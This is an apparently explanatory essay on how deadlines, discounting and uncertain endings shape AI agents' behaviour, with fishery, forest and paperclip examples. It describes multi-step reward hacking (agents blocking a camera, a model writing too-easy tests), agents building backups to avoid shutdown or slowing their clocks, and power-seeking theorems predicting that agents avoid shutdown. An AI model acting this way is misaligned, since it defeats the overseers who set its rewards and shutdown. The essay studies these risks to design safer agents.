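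When the reward is an imperfect measure of what the designers want, a system may learn to take several steps that together earn a high reward in a way the designers never intended. This is called multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a way to prevent it called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The system learns to maximize only the reward for its current step, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Part of that reward is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, so the system can still learn to take preparatory steps, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful.

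In an experiment called Camera Dropbox, an agent moved around a small grid with two boxes and a hole. It earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points for every step. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, so the designers expected the agent to deliver one box. But the agent could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera was an investment of a few steps that let the agent earn a second point later. Agents that optimized one step ahead, guided by accurate approval, didn't block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues found that agents became more likely to block it as the horizon lengthened.

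In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, so poor programs could pass. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it hadn't written.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that optimizes over the next M steps. Unlike discounting, it gives substantial weight to nearby rewards and no direct weight to anything beyond that window. It resembles a deadline, except that the window moves forward with the agent.

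In the lake and machine models, a planning window that moves forward each year has different effects from a fixed deadline. Suppose the lake's owner plans over the next ten years, doesn't discount, and makes a new plan every year without anticipating later revisions. Every plan keeps 500 tonnes in the lake until the window ends, but each new plan moves that end back a year, so the lake stays at 500 tonnes. If the stock of machines can grow by 10% a year and machines have no salvage value, an agent that replans in the same way with an 11-year window always plans to start making clips in a year's time, and never does. With a nine-year window, it makes clips immediately and never builds another machine.

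*MONA three month later*, an update from the same team, compares the one-step version to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a chatbot's individual responses and the chatbot is trained to get higher ratings. Lengthening MONA's horizon makes it more like ordinary reinforcement learning, which can improve performance but makes reward hacking more likely.

MONA also has drawbacks. A system trained this way is unlikely to discover a good long-term plan that its overseer doesn't understand, such as move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised experts during its match against Lee Sedol. The system can still cheat in a single step, or persuade the overseer to approve a bad action. The overseer's approval also mustn't depend on what happens later. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results of letting another model finish the task, multi-step reward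 hacking returned.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a learned model as the overseer. Using the original team's released data, Heath confirmed that ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of runs, compared with 0% for MONA with a perfect overseer. In Heath's best run with a learned overseer, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. These pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have had time to learn how to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

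*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* proposes training an agent on a series of short episodes whose lengths it can influence. The agent's reward for an episode shrinks if it has often chosen that length before, so it learns to vary the length. The aim is an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but not between longer and shorter runs. Because the method doesn't shorten the agent's horizon, such an agent could plan carefully for a long run without using resources to extend it.

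### Effects that outlast the deadline

An agent that counts only the paperclips that exist at the deadline has no reason to avoid damage that comes later. Suppose the deadline is the end of year 100, and a cheap furnace would make one extra paperclip by then but poison the lake in year 101. The agent will choose the furnace.

The same applies to anything the agent leaves running. An agent that builds helpers has no reason to give them a deadline too, especially if doing so takes effort. A shutdown penalty that applies only to the original agent wouldn't stop a helper from running for another thousand years.

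Using a series of agents with short deadlines lets designers check the results and intervene before starting each new agent, but it can do more damage to the resource than using one agent with a long deadline. If ten agents each fish the lake for ten years in turn, the first catches 1,125 tonnes and leaves it empty, so the other nine catch nothing. One agent with a 100-year deadline would catch twice as much and keep the lake productive for a century.

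They could instead reward the owner for the fish it leaves, but this works only if they set the reward precisely. If a fish left in the lake is worth 1% less to the owner than a caught fish, the owner still empties the lake on the last day, but if it is worth 1% more, the owner stops fishing for the last four years and leaves about 550 tonnes. Requiring a minimum stock avoids the need for an exact reward, though the owner could still poison the lake and leave exactly the required number of fish in it.

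Agents with later deadlines, or none, can also change what a short-lived agent does. The laundry robot might build a long-lasting machine that gathers resources, and promise those resources to someone in exchange for help folding the laundry now. The robot would then contribute to a long-term plan even though it has no long-term goal.

Trade can also protect a resource. Suppose a buyer with a 1% discount rate wants the lake at the end of year 100. If it still holds 500 tonnes of fish, the lake is worth 1,300 tonnes to the buyer, who can catch 100 tonnes at once and then 12 tonnes a year forever. The owner could catch only 500 tonnes on the last day, so selling the lake intact is better for both, provided the owner can use the payment before the deadline. The buyer's offer gives the living stock a salvage value.

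### Mistakes about the date

An agent that plans for a precise deadline can lose much of its output if the date is wrong. The agent that expects to melt its machines at the end of year 100, with s = 200, makes no clips until the end of year 94. If the deadline comes then, it has more than 12,000 machines and no clips. If the deadline comes ten years later than it expected, it finishes with about 6 million clips instead of the 16 million it could have had, because it melted its machines too soon.

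An owner who empties the lake ten years too early loses 125 tonnes of growth, while one who waits too long loses the final 500 tonnes. An owner who is unsure of the deadline therefore has reason to empty the lake early.

An agent with a shutdown timer may also be unsure whether it has shut down. Critics of Dalrymple's proposal point out that the agent could build another machine to check, or to finish the job if the shutdown fails. An agent that has completed its task with half a day left may have no better use for the time. Dalrymple replies that building the machine won't be worth the effort if the penalty isn't too large.

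A smaller penalty gives the robot much less reason to build a backup, but it also weakens the guarantee that the robot will shut down. In the laundry example, with a penalty of C = 1,000, raising the chance of shutdown by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 10 points, as much as the entire task. With C = 10, it is worth only a tenth of a point, but the general guarantee then allows up to a 10% chance that the robot fails to shut down.

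The way a deadline is defined can cause trouble even if the agent's clock is perfect. Dalrymple's argument against tampering assumes that the reward depends on the actual time. If it depends on what a clock shows, the agent can gain time by slowing the clock. For an agent whose machines grow by 10% a year, running the clock at half speed turns a 100-year deadline into 200 years, and the extra century multiplies its machines by another factor of about 22,000.

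Training may also fail to teach the agent that there is a deadline. If every training run lasts ten minutes, a robot whose goal is to fold laundry for ten minutes and a robot whose goal is to fold laundry forever can behave identically and earn the same rewards. Their behavior would differ only if they ran for longer than ten minutes. Researchers call this problem goal misgeneralization. MONA doesn't directly solve it, because MONA changes what training rewards but can't guarantee what goal the system learns.

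## Uncertain endings and discount rates that change with delay

An agent often can't know when its task will end. It may run for centuries, or someone may switch it off next week. The hazard rate h is the yearly chance that the agent stops or loses its resource. If h is constant, an agent that doesn't discount at all should make the same choices as one that faces no such risk but discounts at the rate h.

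### A steady risk works like impatience

In 1965, Menahem Yaari explained discounting as a response to uncertainty about whether a future reward will be received. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, illustrate this with a blackbird waiting by a bush for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may strip the bush first, so the bird should value the ripe berries less the longer it has to wait. Similarly, *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* notes that a creditor should charge more interest when the borrower is more likely to default.

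Suppose the owner of the lake has no time preference but runs a 3% risk each year of losing the lake for good. A catch planned for year t then has a 0.97^t chance of happening, which is the weight that a discount factor of 0.97 would give it. With K at 1,000 tonnes and r at 5% as before, putting h in place of δ in the fishery rule gives a best stock of

(K/2)(1 − h/r) = 500 × (1 − 0.03/0.05) = 200 tonnes.

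The owner does best by keeping 0.2K, while an owner who faced no risk would keep 0.5K. The owner catches 800 tonnes at once and then 8 tonnes a year for an average of about 33 years, for an expected total of 1,067 tonnes. Keeping 500 tonnes would give an expected total of only 917 tonnes, less than emptying the lake on the first day.

An owner who knew the date of the loss could treat it as a deadline and keep 500 tonnes of fish in the lake until the last day. If the date was 33 years away on average, the expected total would be about 1,417 tonnes, so knowing the date adds 350 tonnes. An owner who doesn't know the date keeps fewer fish throughout, but leaves 200 tonnes in the lake at the end.

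The hazard rate adds to the discount rate, so an owner with a 1% discount rate and a 3% hazard rate keeps 100 tonnes, as an owner with a 4% discount rate and no risk would. A constant hazard rate h also gives an undiscounted agent with self-copying machines a reason to stop building more, but only once their number grows by less than about h a year.

The risk has this effect only if the agent can escape it by acting sooner. Fish that the owner has already caught still count after the lake is gone. Suppose instead that an agent cares only about how many clips exist in year 100, and the danger is a disaster that would destroy everything, including its clips. Making the clips early wouldn't save them, so the risk lowers the score of every plan by the same proportion and doesn't change which plan is best. The agent's shutdown may not matter either, if a successor would take over the lake and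 pursue the same goal.

### Whether to build the rate into the goal

Some people who discuss rational agents online think a sensible agent should end up with a discount rate that matches the world, such as the rate at which paperclips decay or the real rate of interest. Others think an agent can have any goal, including a preference for earlier results for their own sake, and doesn't have to justify it by pointing to risks.

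The two kinds of discounting lead to different behavior when the risk can change. Suppose a guard could reduce the yearly risk of losing the lake from 3% to 1%. The expected catch would rise from 1,067 tonnes to 1,800, so an owner who discounts only because of the risk should give up as much as 733 tonnes to hire the guard. An owner who faces no risk, but whose goal includes a 3% discount rate, would give up nothing. One participant proposed a test based on this difference, in which an agent that discounts less after its life becomes safer is judged to have been responding to danger. Another objected that an agent might fail to adjust because it reasons badly, so the test can't fully separate its goals from its mistakes.

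Building the rate into the goal also risks counting the same danger twice. If the owner already takes the 3% risk into account, and a designer adds a 3% discount rate for the same risk, the owner acts on a combined rate of 6% and empties the lake. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention an argument that explicit discounting is unnecessary because a model of the environment can include the risks of delay. They add that an explicit discount factor lets a designer directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is. On balance, it seems better to represent the risk only in the agent's beliefs, which new information can change.

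Limited computing power can look like discounting too. A weak chess program searches only a few moves ahead, so it takes bait that loses it the game later. Some people count this as discounting. Others reply that the program still gives the final result full weight but fails to foresee it. A faster computer would let the program search further ahead, but it wouldn't lower an agent's discount rate.

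### When using the resource makes its loss more likely

In the example so far, the owner's fishing has had no effect on the risk. In a real lake, a small stock may be more likely to collapse. If so, leaving fish in the water also protects the rest of the stock.

Suppose the yearly chance of a total collapse is 6 divided by the number of tonnes of fish in the lake, so that it is again 3% at 200 tonnes but only 1% at 600. The owner's expected catch is then largest with a stock of 600 tonnes, more than the owner would keep if there were no risk.

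| Yearly risk of losing all the fish | Best stock | Expected total catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 tonnes | no finite value |
| 3%, whatever the stock | 200 tonnes | 1,067 tonnes |
| 3% at 200 tonnes, falling slightly to 2.7% at 500 | about 233 tonnes | 1,068 tonnes |
| 3% at 200 tonnes, falling steeply to 1% at 600 | 600 tonnes | 1,600 tonnes |

The risk of losing the stock gives the owner a reason to catch fish sooner, but because the risk falls as the stock grows, the owner also has a reason to leave fish in the water. In the third row the risk hardly depends on the stock, so the owner still keeps less than half of what an owner who faced no risk would keep.

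Economists have found the same ambiguity in more general models. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2011), in *Optimal management with potential regime shifts*, report that earlier studies of stocks that might collapse disagreed about whether the threat makes the best policy more or less cautious. They get a clear answer for shifts that instead change how the resource grows. If depletion makes such a shift more likely, the best policy is to keep a larger stock.

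In the lake example, suppose the danger is that the fish will grow half as fast in the future, and the owner discounts at 1%. Fish left in the lake can still be caught after the shift, so the owner has no reason to hurry. Keeping more fish makes the shift less likely, and nothing now offsets that reason to hold back. According to Engström and Gars (2019), earlier research suggests that the case for precaution may also depend on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk and how bad conditions would be after the shift.

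### Agents that stop when they run out

An agent can also bring about its own end by running out of resources. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards, and which has to stop if the budget reaches zero. The agent aims only to maximize its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds, and it has no built-in preference for safety or risk.

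One example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's patience. Each round, it can ask a question, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. A question always earns 1 point. A moderate answer earns 10 points 90% of the time and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A detailed answer earns 10 points 95% of the time and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

With plenty of patience left, the assistant gives moderate answers. When only 10 points of patience and one round remain, it can lose at most those 10 points, because the user leaves once they are gone. This limit raises the average for a moderate answer to 8 and for a detailed answer to 9, so the assistant chooses the detailed answer, which has the worst possible outcome. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, after the rule that protects a company's owners from debts larger than their investment.

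With many rounds left, the assistant would lose much more by driving the user away. Asking 11 questions would safely raise the budget from 10 to 21 points, enough to survive one bad moderate answer, but the assistant would earn about 66 points less than it would at 7 a round. It could instead risk one detailed answer and then ask one question. With 100 rounds left, it would lose about 40 points on average this way, mostly because of the 5% chance of losing all later rounds. With 200 rounds left, it would lose about 75. This rough estimate fits the calculation by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in which the agent stops choosing the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

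When resources are scarce, an agent with a long horizon protects them, while one with a short horizon gambles. A larger penalty wouldn't stop the gambling. Raising the loss from 100 points to 1,000 changes nothing for an assistant that has only 10 to lose, although the user might suffer the full damage. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a designer has to reward a safe alternative instead, which may not be possible if every available action can lead to the bad outcome. The owner of the lake, with few fish left and little time, may therefore use a method that could poison the water, however large the fine is.

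Jarne Ornia and colleagues simplify their model by assuming a single resource, perfect planning, and an agent that knows all the probabilities and rewards. Real agents have to learn these probabilities, and those short of resources can make only a few mistakes while learning before they run out.

### Unknown risks and hyperbolic discounting

An owner may not know the hazard rate either. Suppose it is equally likely to be 2% or 20% a year. The expected risk for the first year is 11%. If the owner still has the lake after 20 years, the rate is almost certainly 2%, because at 20% the owner would probably have lost the lake long before. The expected risk for the next year is then about 2.3%.

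A distant catch matters only if the lake survives until then, and a lake that survives is probably a safe one. The owner should therefore use a lower discount rate for later years. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this to explain why people and animals don't discount at a constant rate. If the unknown hazard rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, in which low rates are the most likely, a result t years away gets a weight of

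1/(1 + kt).

Uncertainty about the hazard rate can lead to hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) gives the discount rate at delay t as k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.2, it starts at 20% a year and falls to 10% at a delay of five years and 4% at 20 years. A result 50 years away keeps about 9% of its value, compared with less than 0.01% for an owner who is certain that the hazard rate is 20%.

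If a lake faces an unknown but constant risk, this leads its owner to conserve more over time. If k is 0.02, the owner starts with 300 tonnes of fish and builds the stock up to 400 by year 50, provided nothing has gone wrong. The owner can plan this from the beginning and never has a reason to change the plan.

The forum post *Hyperbolic discounting is rational* links to a paper in which J. Doyne Farmer and John Geanakoplos defend the same kind of discounting by arguing that future discount rates are uncertain. Dasgupta and Maskin mention that Martin Weitzman reached a result like Sozou's while arguing that governments should use declining rates for public investments.

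### Plans that reverse themselves

An agent that discounts hyperbolically can reverse its earlier choices if it applies the same weights each year, counting every delay from the present. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days, they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

Suppose an agent owns a forest in which one block of trees becomes ready to cut each year, and it weights wood received t years from now by 1/(1 + 0.2t). It can cut a block for 100 tonnes of wood as soon as it is ready, or wait five years and get 150. For a block that is ready now, cutting is worth 100 and waiting is worth 150/2 = 75, so the agent cuts. For a block that will be ready in 20 years, cutting on time is worth 100/5 = 20 and waiting is worth 150/6 = 25, so the agent plans to wait.

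When a block is five years from being ready, the agent values the two options equally, and after that it prefers to cut on time. The same reversal happens with every block, so the agent always plans to conserve in the distant future but never carries out those plans.

An agent with a constant discount factor can't change its mind in this way. If γ is above about 0.92, it prefers to wait five years for 50% more wood, whether the block is ready today or in a century. If γ is lower, it never wants to wait. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that when the weights depend only on the delay, only constant, or exponential, discounting avoids reversals.

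Sozou's argument doesn't explain these reversals, as Dasgupta and Maskin point out. An owner who discounts because of an unknown risk lowers their estimate of it with each safe year. After 20 safe years, the expected hazard rate has fallen from 20% to 4%. Waiting for 150 tonnes is then worth 150/1.2 = 125, so the owner is more willing to wait than before.

Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation, based on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose the blackbird can watch either a bush of raspberries or a bush of blackberries, which are better but usually ripen later. Either may ripen early, and that chance adds more to the value of the blackberries because they are the better fruit. If weeks pass and the blackberries show no sign of ripening, the chance of an early meal shrinks, and the bird may do best to switch to the raspberries. This reversal is a sound response to new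 information, and it becomes a mistake only if the bird follows the same instinct when the timing is certain.

### Binding a later self, or changing it

An agent that expects to break its plans can take the choice away from its later self. Strotz described people who put aside money for Christmas early in the year and then spent it on summer vacations. Some avoided this by using accounts that made the money hard to withdraw. In experiments that began in the 1970s, pigeons chose between a small, early food reward and a larger, later one, and could change their choice before the food came. Some often switched to the small reward, but many of those birds eventually learned to peck a key that disabled switching, and then chose the larger reward.

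The forest owner could do the same by signing a contract not to cut a block until year 25. Waiting is worth 25 tonnes today and cutting in year 20 is worth 20, so the owner should be willing to give up as much as 5 tonnes for the contract.

If no such contract is available, the agent can plan around what its later self will do. Suppose planting a block means giving up 22 tonnes of wood today. An agent that expects to follow its own plan values the harvest at 25 tonnes today, so it plants. It then cuts the trees in year 20, for a harvest worth only 20 by the standards it had when it planted. An agent that foresees this doesn't plant, which avoids a loss by its present standards but leaves it without a forest.

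Lattimore and Hutter treat such planning as a game between the agent and its future selves. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the game has at least one equilibrium, a plan that no single self would want to depart from if the others followed it. But the game may have several equilibria, and the selves may not all expect the same one. *Being serious about non-commitment* applies a similar approach to an economic model in which a decision-maker saves capital over time.

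The agent could also change how it discounts. Lattimore and Hutter let the discount weights depend on the agent's age to find which changes would make its plans consistent. Plans are consistent in every environment only if the weights the agent uses later are proportional to those it gave the same dates at the start. Exponential discounting and fixed deadlines meet this condition. A planning window that moves forward with the agent does not, which is why the agent with the 11-year window never started making clips.

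This result shows that the forest owner should want to fix its current weights to calendar dates, so that year 20 always counts for 1/5 and year 25 for 1/6. It doesn't need a constant discount rate. After the change, it still cuts the blocks that become ready in the next five years, but it lets all the later ones grow to 150 tonnes. Its choices then match those of an owner who discounts because of an unknown risk and becomes more patient with each safe year. Unlike an agent with a constant rate, an agent whose discount rate changes with delay has a reason to rewrite its own discounting, because the change gets it more of what it wants today.

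Small inconsistencies in an agent's discounting do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent's loss, judged by its original weights, can't exceed the sum of the changes in its weights over time, apart from a small allowance for the far future. Rounding errors in an exponential discount factor therefore don't matter much, and neither does ignoring everything beyond a sufficiently distant date.

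### Time preferences in language models

Researchers have tried to measure how language models discount by asking them to choose between sums of money. In *LLM economicus* (2024), the choices involved up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. All the models in that study discounted the future more steeply than people do.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbola fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o much better than an exponential curve did, and across several models the hyperbolic fit improved with model size. Their main analysis excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

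Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. That goes further than the fit supports, because the shape of the curve doesn't determine how patient a model is. A hyperbolic discounter with a large enough k cares very little about next year. The experiment also can't show whether a model would reverse its plans, because one option was always immediate. Testing for reversals would require offering the same pair of sums again with both delayed. The curve might also come from a mixture of answers, since the average of exponential curves with different rates is roughly hyperbolic.

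Later work casts doubt on whether many models have a stable discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting. A consistent chooser should become less willing to wait as the delay grows, and more willing as the payment rises. Most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, didn't follow this pattern.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models given a standard 27-question test of patience had values of k below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. The 2024 result was the opposite, but the studies used different models and questions, so the difference doesn't show that models have become more patient. Reasoning step by step made a small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

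Taken literally, even these patient answers describe an owner who would catch nearly all the fish now and plan to let the lake recover later. A k of one eighth of the human value is a discount rate of about 0.16% a day, or almost 60% a year at first, while the fish grow by at most 5% a year. But hypothetical questions about money are weak evidence that a model has this preference. A person who can borrow and lend should use the market interest rate to choose between payments on different dates, however patient they are about other things. A model may also repeat what people in its training data tend to say about such offers.

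Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could apply a deadline. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the money was needed within one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the study's main model, picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. The only models that chose correctly in at least 95% of cases were the most advanced commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some smaller Claude models, which used a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

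Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also make Qwen3-4B favor long-term or short-term answers by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity. The strongest setting they report in detail multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. A preference that depends this much on wording, order and intervention is a poor basis for predicting how a model would manage a forest for a century.

Choices made over several rounds are closer to behavior, but they raise the same problem as the chess program. A model that takes everything at once may discount later rounds heavily, or it may not plan that far ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate these explanations by fitting a discount factor to a model's choices, along with terms for planning only one step ahead, repeating the previous action, and choosing at random.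 If short planning explains the choices better than discounting, telling the model that the lake will be empty next year could be enough to make it stop fishing, whereas a model that discounted at 60% a year would already have taken that into account.

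## Does an agent that conserves leave anything alone?

A patient agent may keep a forest standing for a thousand years and still take all the new wood that grows in it. People who hope that patient machines will conserve resources usually also want them to leave some of the wood for others, or to stay out of the forest altogether. Whether a machine would do either depends on what it could gain from using the forest.

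### When a region stays untouched

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to test Omohundro's claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources. The model divides the universe into regions, such as a workshop, an asteroid, or a forest where people live. Each region is in one of a finite number of states. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region, and the action and the region's current state determine the region's next state.

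The agent also has a pool of resources, such as energy, materials, machines and techniques. At each step it divides the pool among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce more. The agent halts after a finite number of steps. Its score is the sum of the values it places on the final states of all the regions, and it follows the plan with the highest score.

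An agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's final states equally. For example, a paperclip maximizer might care only about the clips in its workshop and be indifferent to the forest. Because regions affect each other only through the pool, its only reason to act in the forest would be to get resources for the workshop.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and has no permanent cost, although it may need some resources to get started. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later pay it back. (The formal definition is stricter than the example. Every step has to return at least what it used, so an investment that leaves the agent short for a few years doesn't strictly count.)

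Suppose the agent can extract resources from the forest using only resources it can spare. If the extracted resources let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it ever could without them, every optimal plan takes something from the forest. Even if they are useless, at least one optimal plan takes something, because the agent loses nothing by doing so.

Suppose the maximizer can make 100 clips without the forest and 140 with charcoal from it. If it is indifferent to the forest, it makes the charcoal. It also makes the charcoal if the difference between the forest's best and worst states is worth only 30 clips to it, because the charcoal adds 40. If the difference is worth 50 clips, the proof no longer applies, and the maximizer may leave the forest alone.

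An agent may leave a region alone if interfering would use more resources than it yields, or if the agent cares enough about the region's present state. It may also leave the region alone if it has no use for the extra resources, but only by luck, since plans that strip the region score just as well.

But caring about a region doesn't always protect it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it cares about some regions more than others.

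In a region it doesn't care about, the agent burns all the bits or all but one, provided the other regions contain at least as many 0s as this region has bits. In a region it does care about, it leaves at most one 0 and changes the others into 1s or burns them. Similarly, an agent that valued tonnes of living wood would replace the trees in an old forest with whatever grew thickest.

The physicist Frank Tipler has suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent with a rich supply elsewhere can still take a smaller one nearby, and would spare it only if taking it wasn't worth the effort. They estimate that a square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds roughly 100 million. Burning all of that matter would therefore yield only as much energy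 as ten days of sunlight, so an agent that plans to stay for centuries would value the land much more than the trees on it.

Time plays little part in this model. The agent doesn't discount, and only the final state counts, much as it would with a deadline. An agent that discounts, or has little time left, would find fewer opportunities to gain resources, because each has to return what was spent on it soon enough. The theorems also don't distinguish clear-cutting from careful harvesting, since both take something from the forest. Distinguishing them requires looking at yearly yields.

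### A forest kept for oneself

Suppose a forest gives 3 units of wood a year while it stands, or 20 units if the agent fells it. A logging crew is available only this year, so the agent must decide now. If only the next five years count, keeping the forest yields 15 units, so the agent fells it. If ten years count, keeping it yields 30 units, so the agent keeps it. Without a deadline, the yearly yield is worth

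3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ),

which equals 20 when γ is 0.85. An agent with a higher discount factor keeps the forest, and one with a lower factor fells it. (If the crew came back every year, an agent with a deadline would wait until its last year to fell the forest, like the lake's owner.)

Both agents take all the wood they can get. Suppose people from a nearby village used to collect 2 units of firewood a year. They lose that firewood either way, because the five-year agent cuts down the forest and the ten-year agent keeps it healthy but fences it off.

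The patient agent has the stronger reason to build that fence. An agent that fells the forest this year would lose at most 2 units to the villagers before it finished. One that keeps the forest for ten years would lose 20, and one with γ = 0.99 and no deadline would lose the equivalent of 200. The longer an agent expects to use a resource, the more it should be willing to spend on keeping others away from it.

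The villagers may still benefit from things the agent doesn't want, such as shade, birds and protection from floods, but only as long as the agent has no better use for the land. Suppose it could build a solar farm there for 50 units, 20 of which would come from the felled wood. The farm would yield the equivalent of 5 units a year, starting this year. The table shows the agent's net gain without discounting.

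| Years that count | Fell the forest | Keep it and cut the growth | Fell it and build a solar farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 15 | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| 50 | 20 | 150 | 220 |

Only agents with a moderately long horizon keep the forest. Without a deadline, the agent keeps it if its discount factor is between 0.85 and about 0.93. A less patient agent clears it to get the wood now, and a more patient one clears it to use the land. In an earlier example, a patient agent had a reason to clear a forest because machines grew faster, but here a fixed yearly income from the land is reason enough.

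In the same way, an agent that stores energy for the distant future would conserve the Sun by stopping it from shining.

### Would a fragile agent be gentler?

Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objects that the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has no needs. Its resources never decay, it knows everything about the universe, and it exists independently of the resources it uses. Neyer grants that correcting any one of these assumptions would change little. But a real machine is made of parts that break, and it can't be sure what else it depends on, so it could destroy itself by taking something it needs left in place.

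A machine in a data center needs chips, cooling pumps and a power plant, as well as the people who maintain them and the factories and trade routes that supply the parts. It may stop running if it underestimates how much of the world it depends on, whereas overestimating means sparing some things it could have used. Neyer therefore expects a sensible machine to err on the side of supporting the people and other complex agents around it.

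In the forest example, the five-year agent gains only 5 units by felling the forest instead of keeping it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the forest protects the agent's water supply, which is worth 300 units to the agent. Felling the forest then carries an expected loss of 6 units, so the agent should keep it.

In a comment on Neyer's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this a good argument against suddenly killing humans, but not against gradually automating their work. He pointed out that many rulers who needed cheap labor enslaved people instead of treating them gently. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, argued that a machine would depend on human-made chips only at first, and that it would leave existing power plants alone until it had built something better.

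Neyer replied that humans would be hard to replace because they repair themselves, are made of abundant materials and run on about 90 watts. Neyer, who had worked on data centers at Google, said it is very hard to get a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably. Hobson thought robots would suffice even at a tenth of human speed, as long as they were reliable and the machine could use them to build something better, because even a million years is short on a cosmic timescale.

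Hobson's point about timescales assumes a patient agent. Suppose a machine uses 10 units a year to support the people who run its power plant. It could replace them with robots that take 300 units to develop and 2 units a year to run. The robots would save 8 units a year, so the total savings would exceed the 300 units in the 38th year. A machine with a 30-year deadline would keep the people, and so would one with no deadline and a discount factor below about 0.973. A machine's dependence on people therefore protects them better when the machine is impatient, because a patient machine has time to make itself independent.

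Neyer also argued that copying itself wouldn't free a machine from the risk of breaking down, because if two copies disagreed, each might conclude that the other was faulty. Hobson found it inconsistent to expect a machine to fear an exact copy of itself but cooperate with humans, whose goals are completely different. He suggested that three copies could settle disagreements by voting.

A further comment by Aaro Salosensaari partly defended Neyer but also showed how ignorance could make a machine more dangerous. A machine that didn't understand where computers come from might copy itself into every available data center, leaving no computing power for the people who build new computers. Neyer's argument works only if the machine is aware of its own ignorance and can reduce the danger to itself by being gentle. If it expects to break down soon whatever it does, the risk acts like a high discount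 rate and gives it a reason to use up the forest.

### The power-seeking theorems

These arguments about the forest concern an agent whose goal is known. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what one can predict about an agent without knowing its goal. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the total discounted reward.

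Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they average over many possible sets of rewards:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total the agent can get starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

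"Tends to be optimal" has a technical meaning here. Any assignment of rewards to states can be shuffled by changing which states get which rewards. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every starting assignment, at least as many of the possible shuffles favor the first action as favor the second.

One of the theorems holds for every discount factor. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and everything it could do after going left has an exact step-by-step counterpart on the right. Then going right tends to be optimal and to give the agent at least as much power as going left. If going right also offers a useful extra option, the same can't be true of going left.

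Few real choices have steps that match this closely. Another theorem doesn't require them to match, but it applies only when γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Such an agent ignores what happens along the way and tends to head for the larger set of places where it could end up. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so the agent tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most sets of rewards make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

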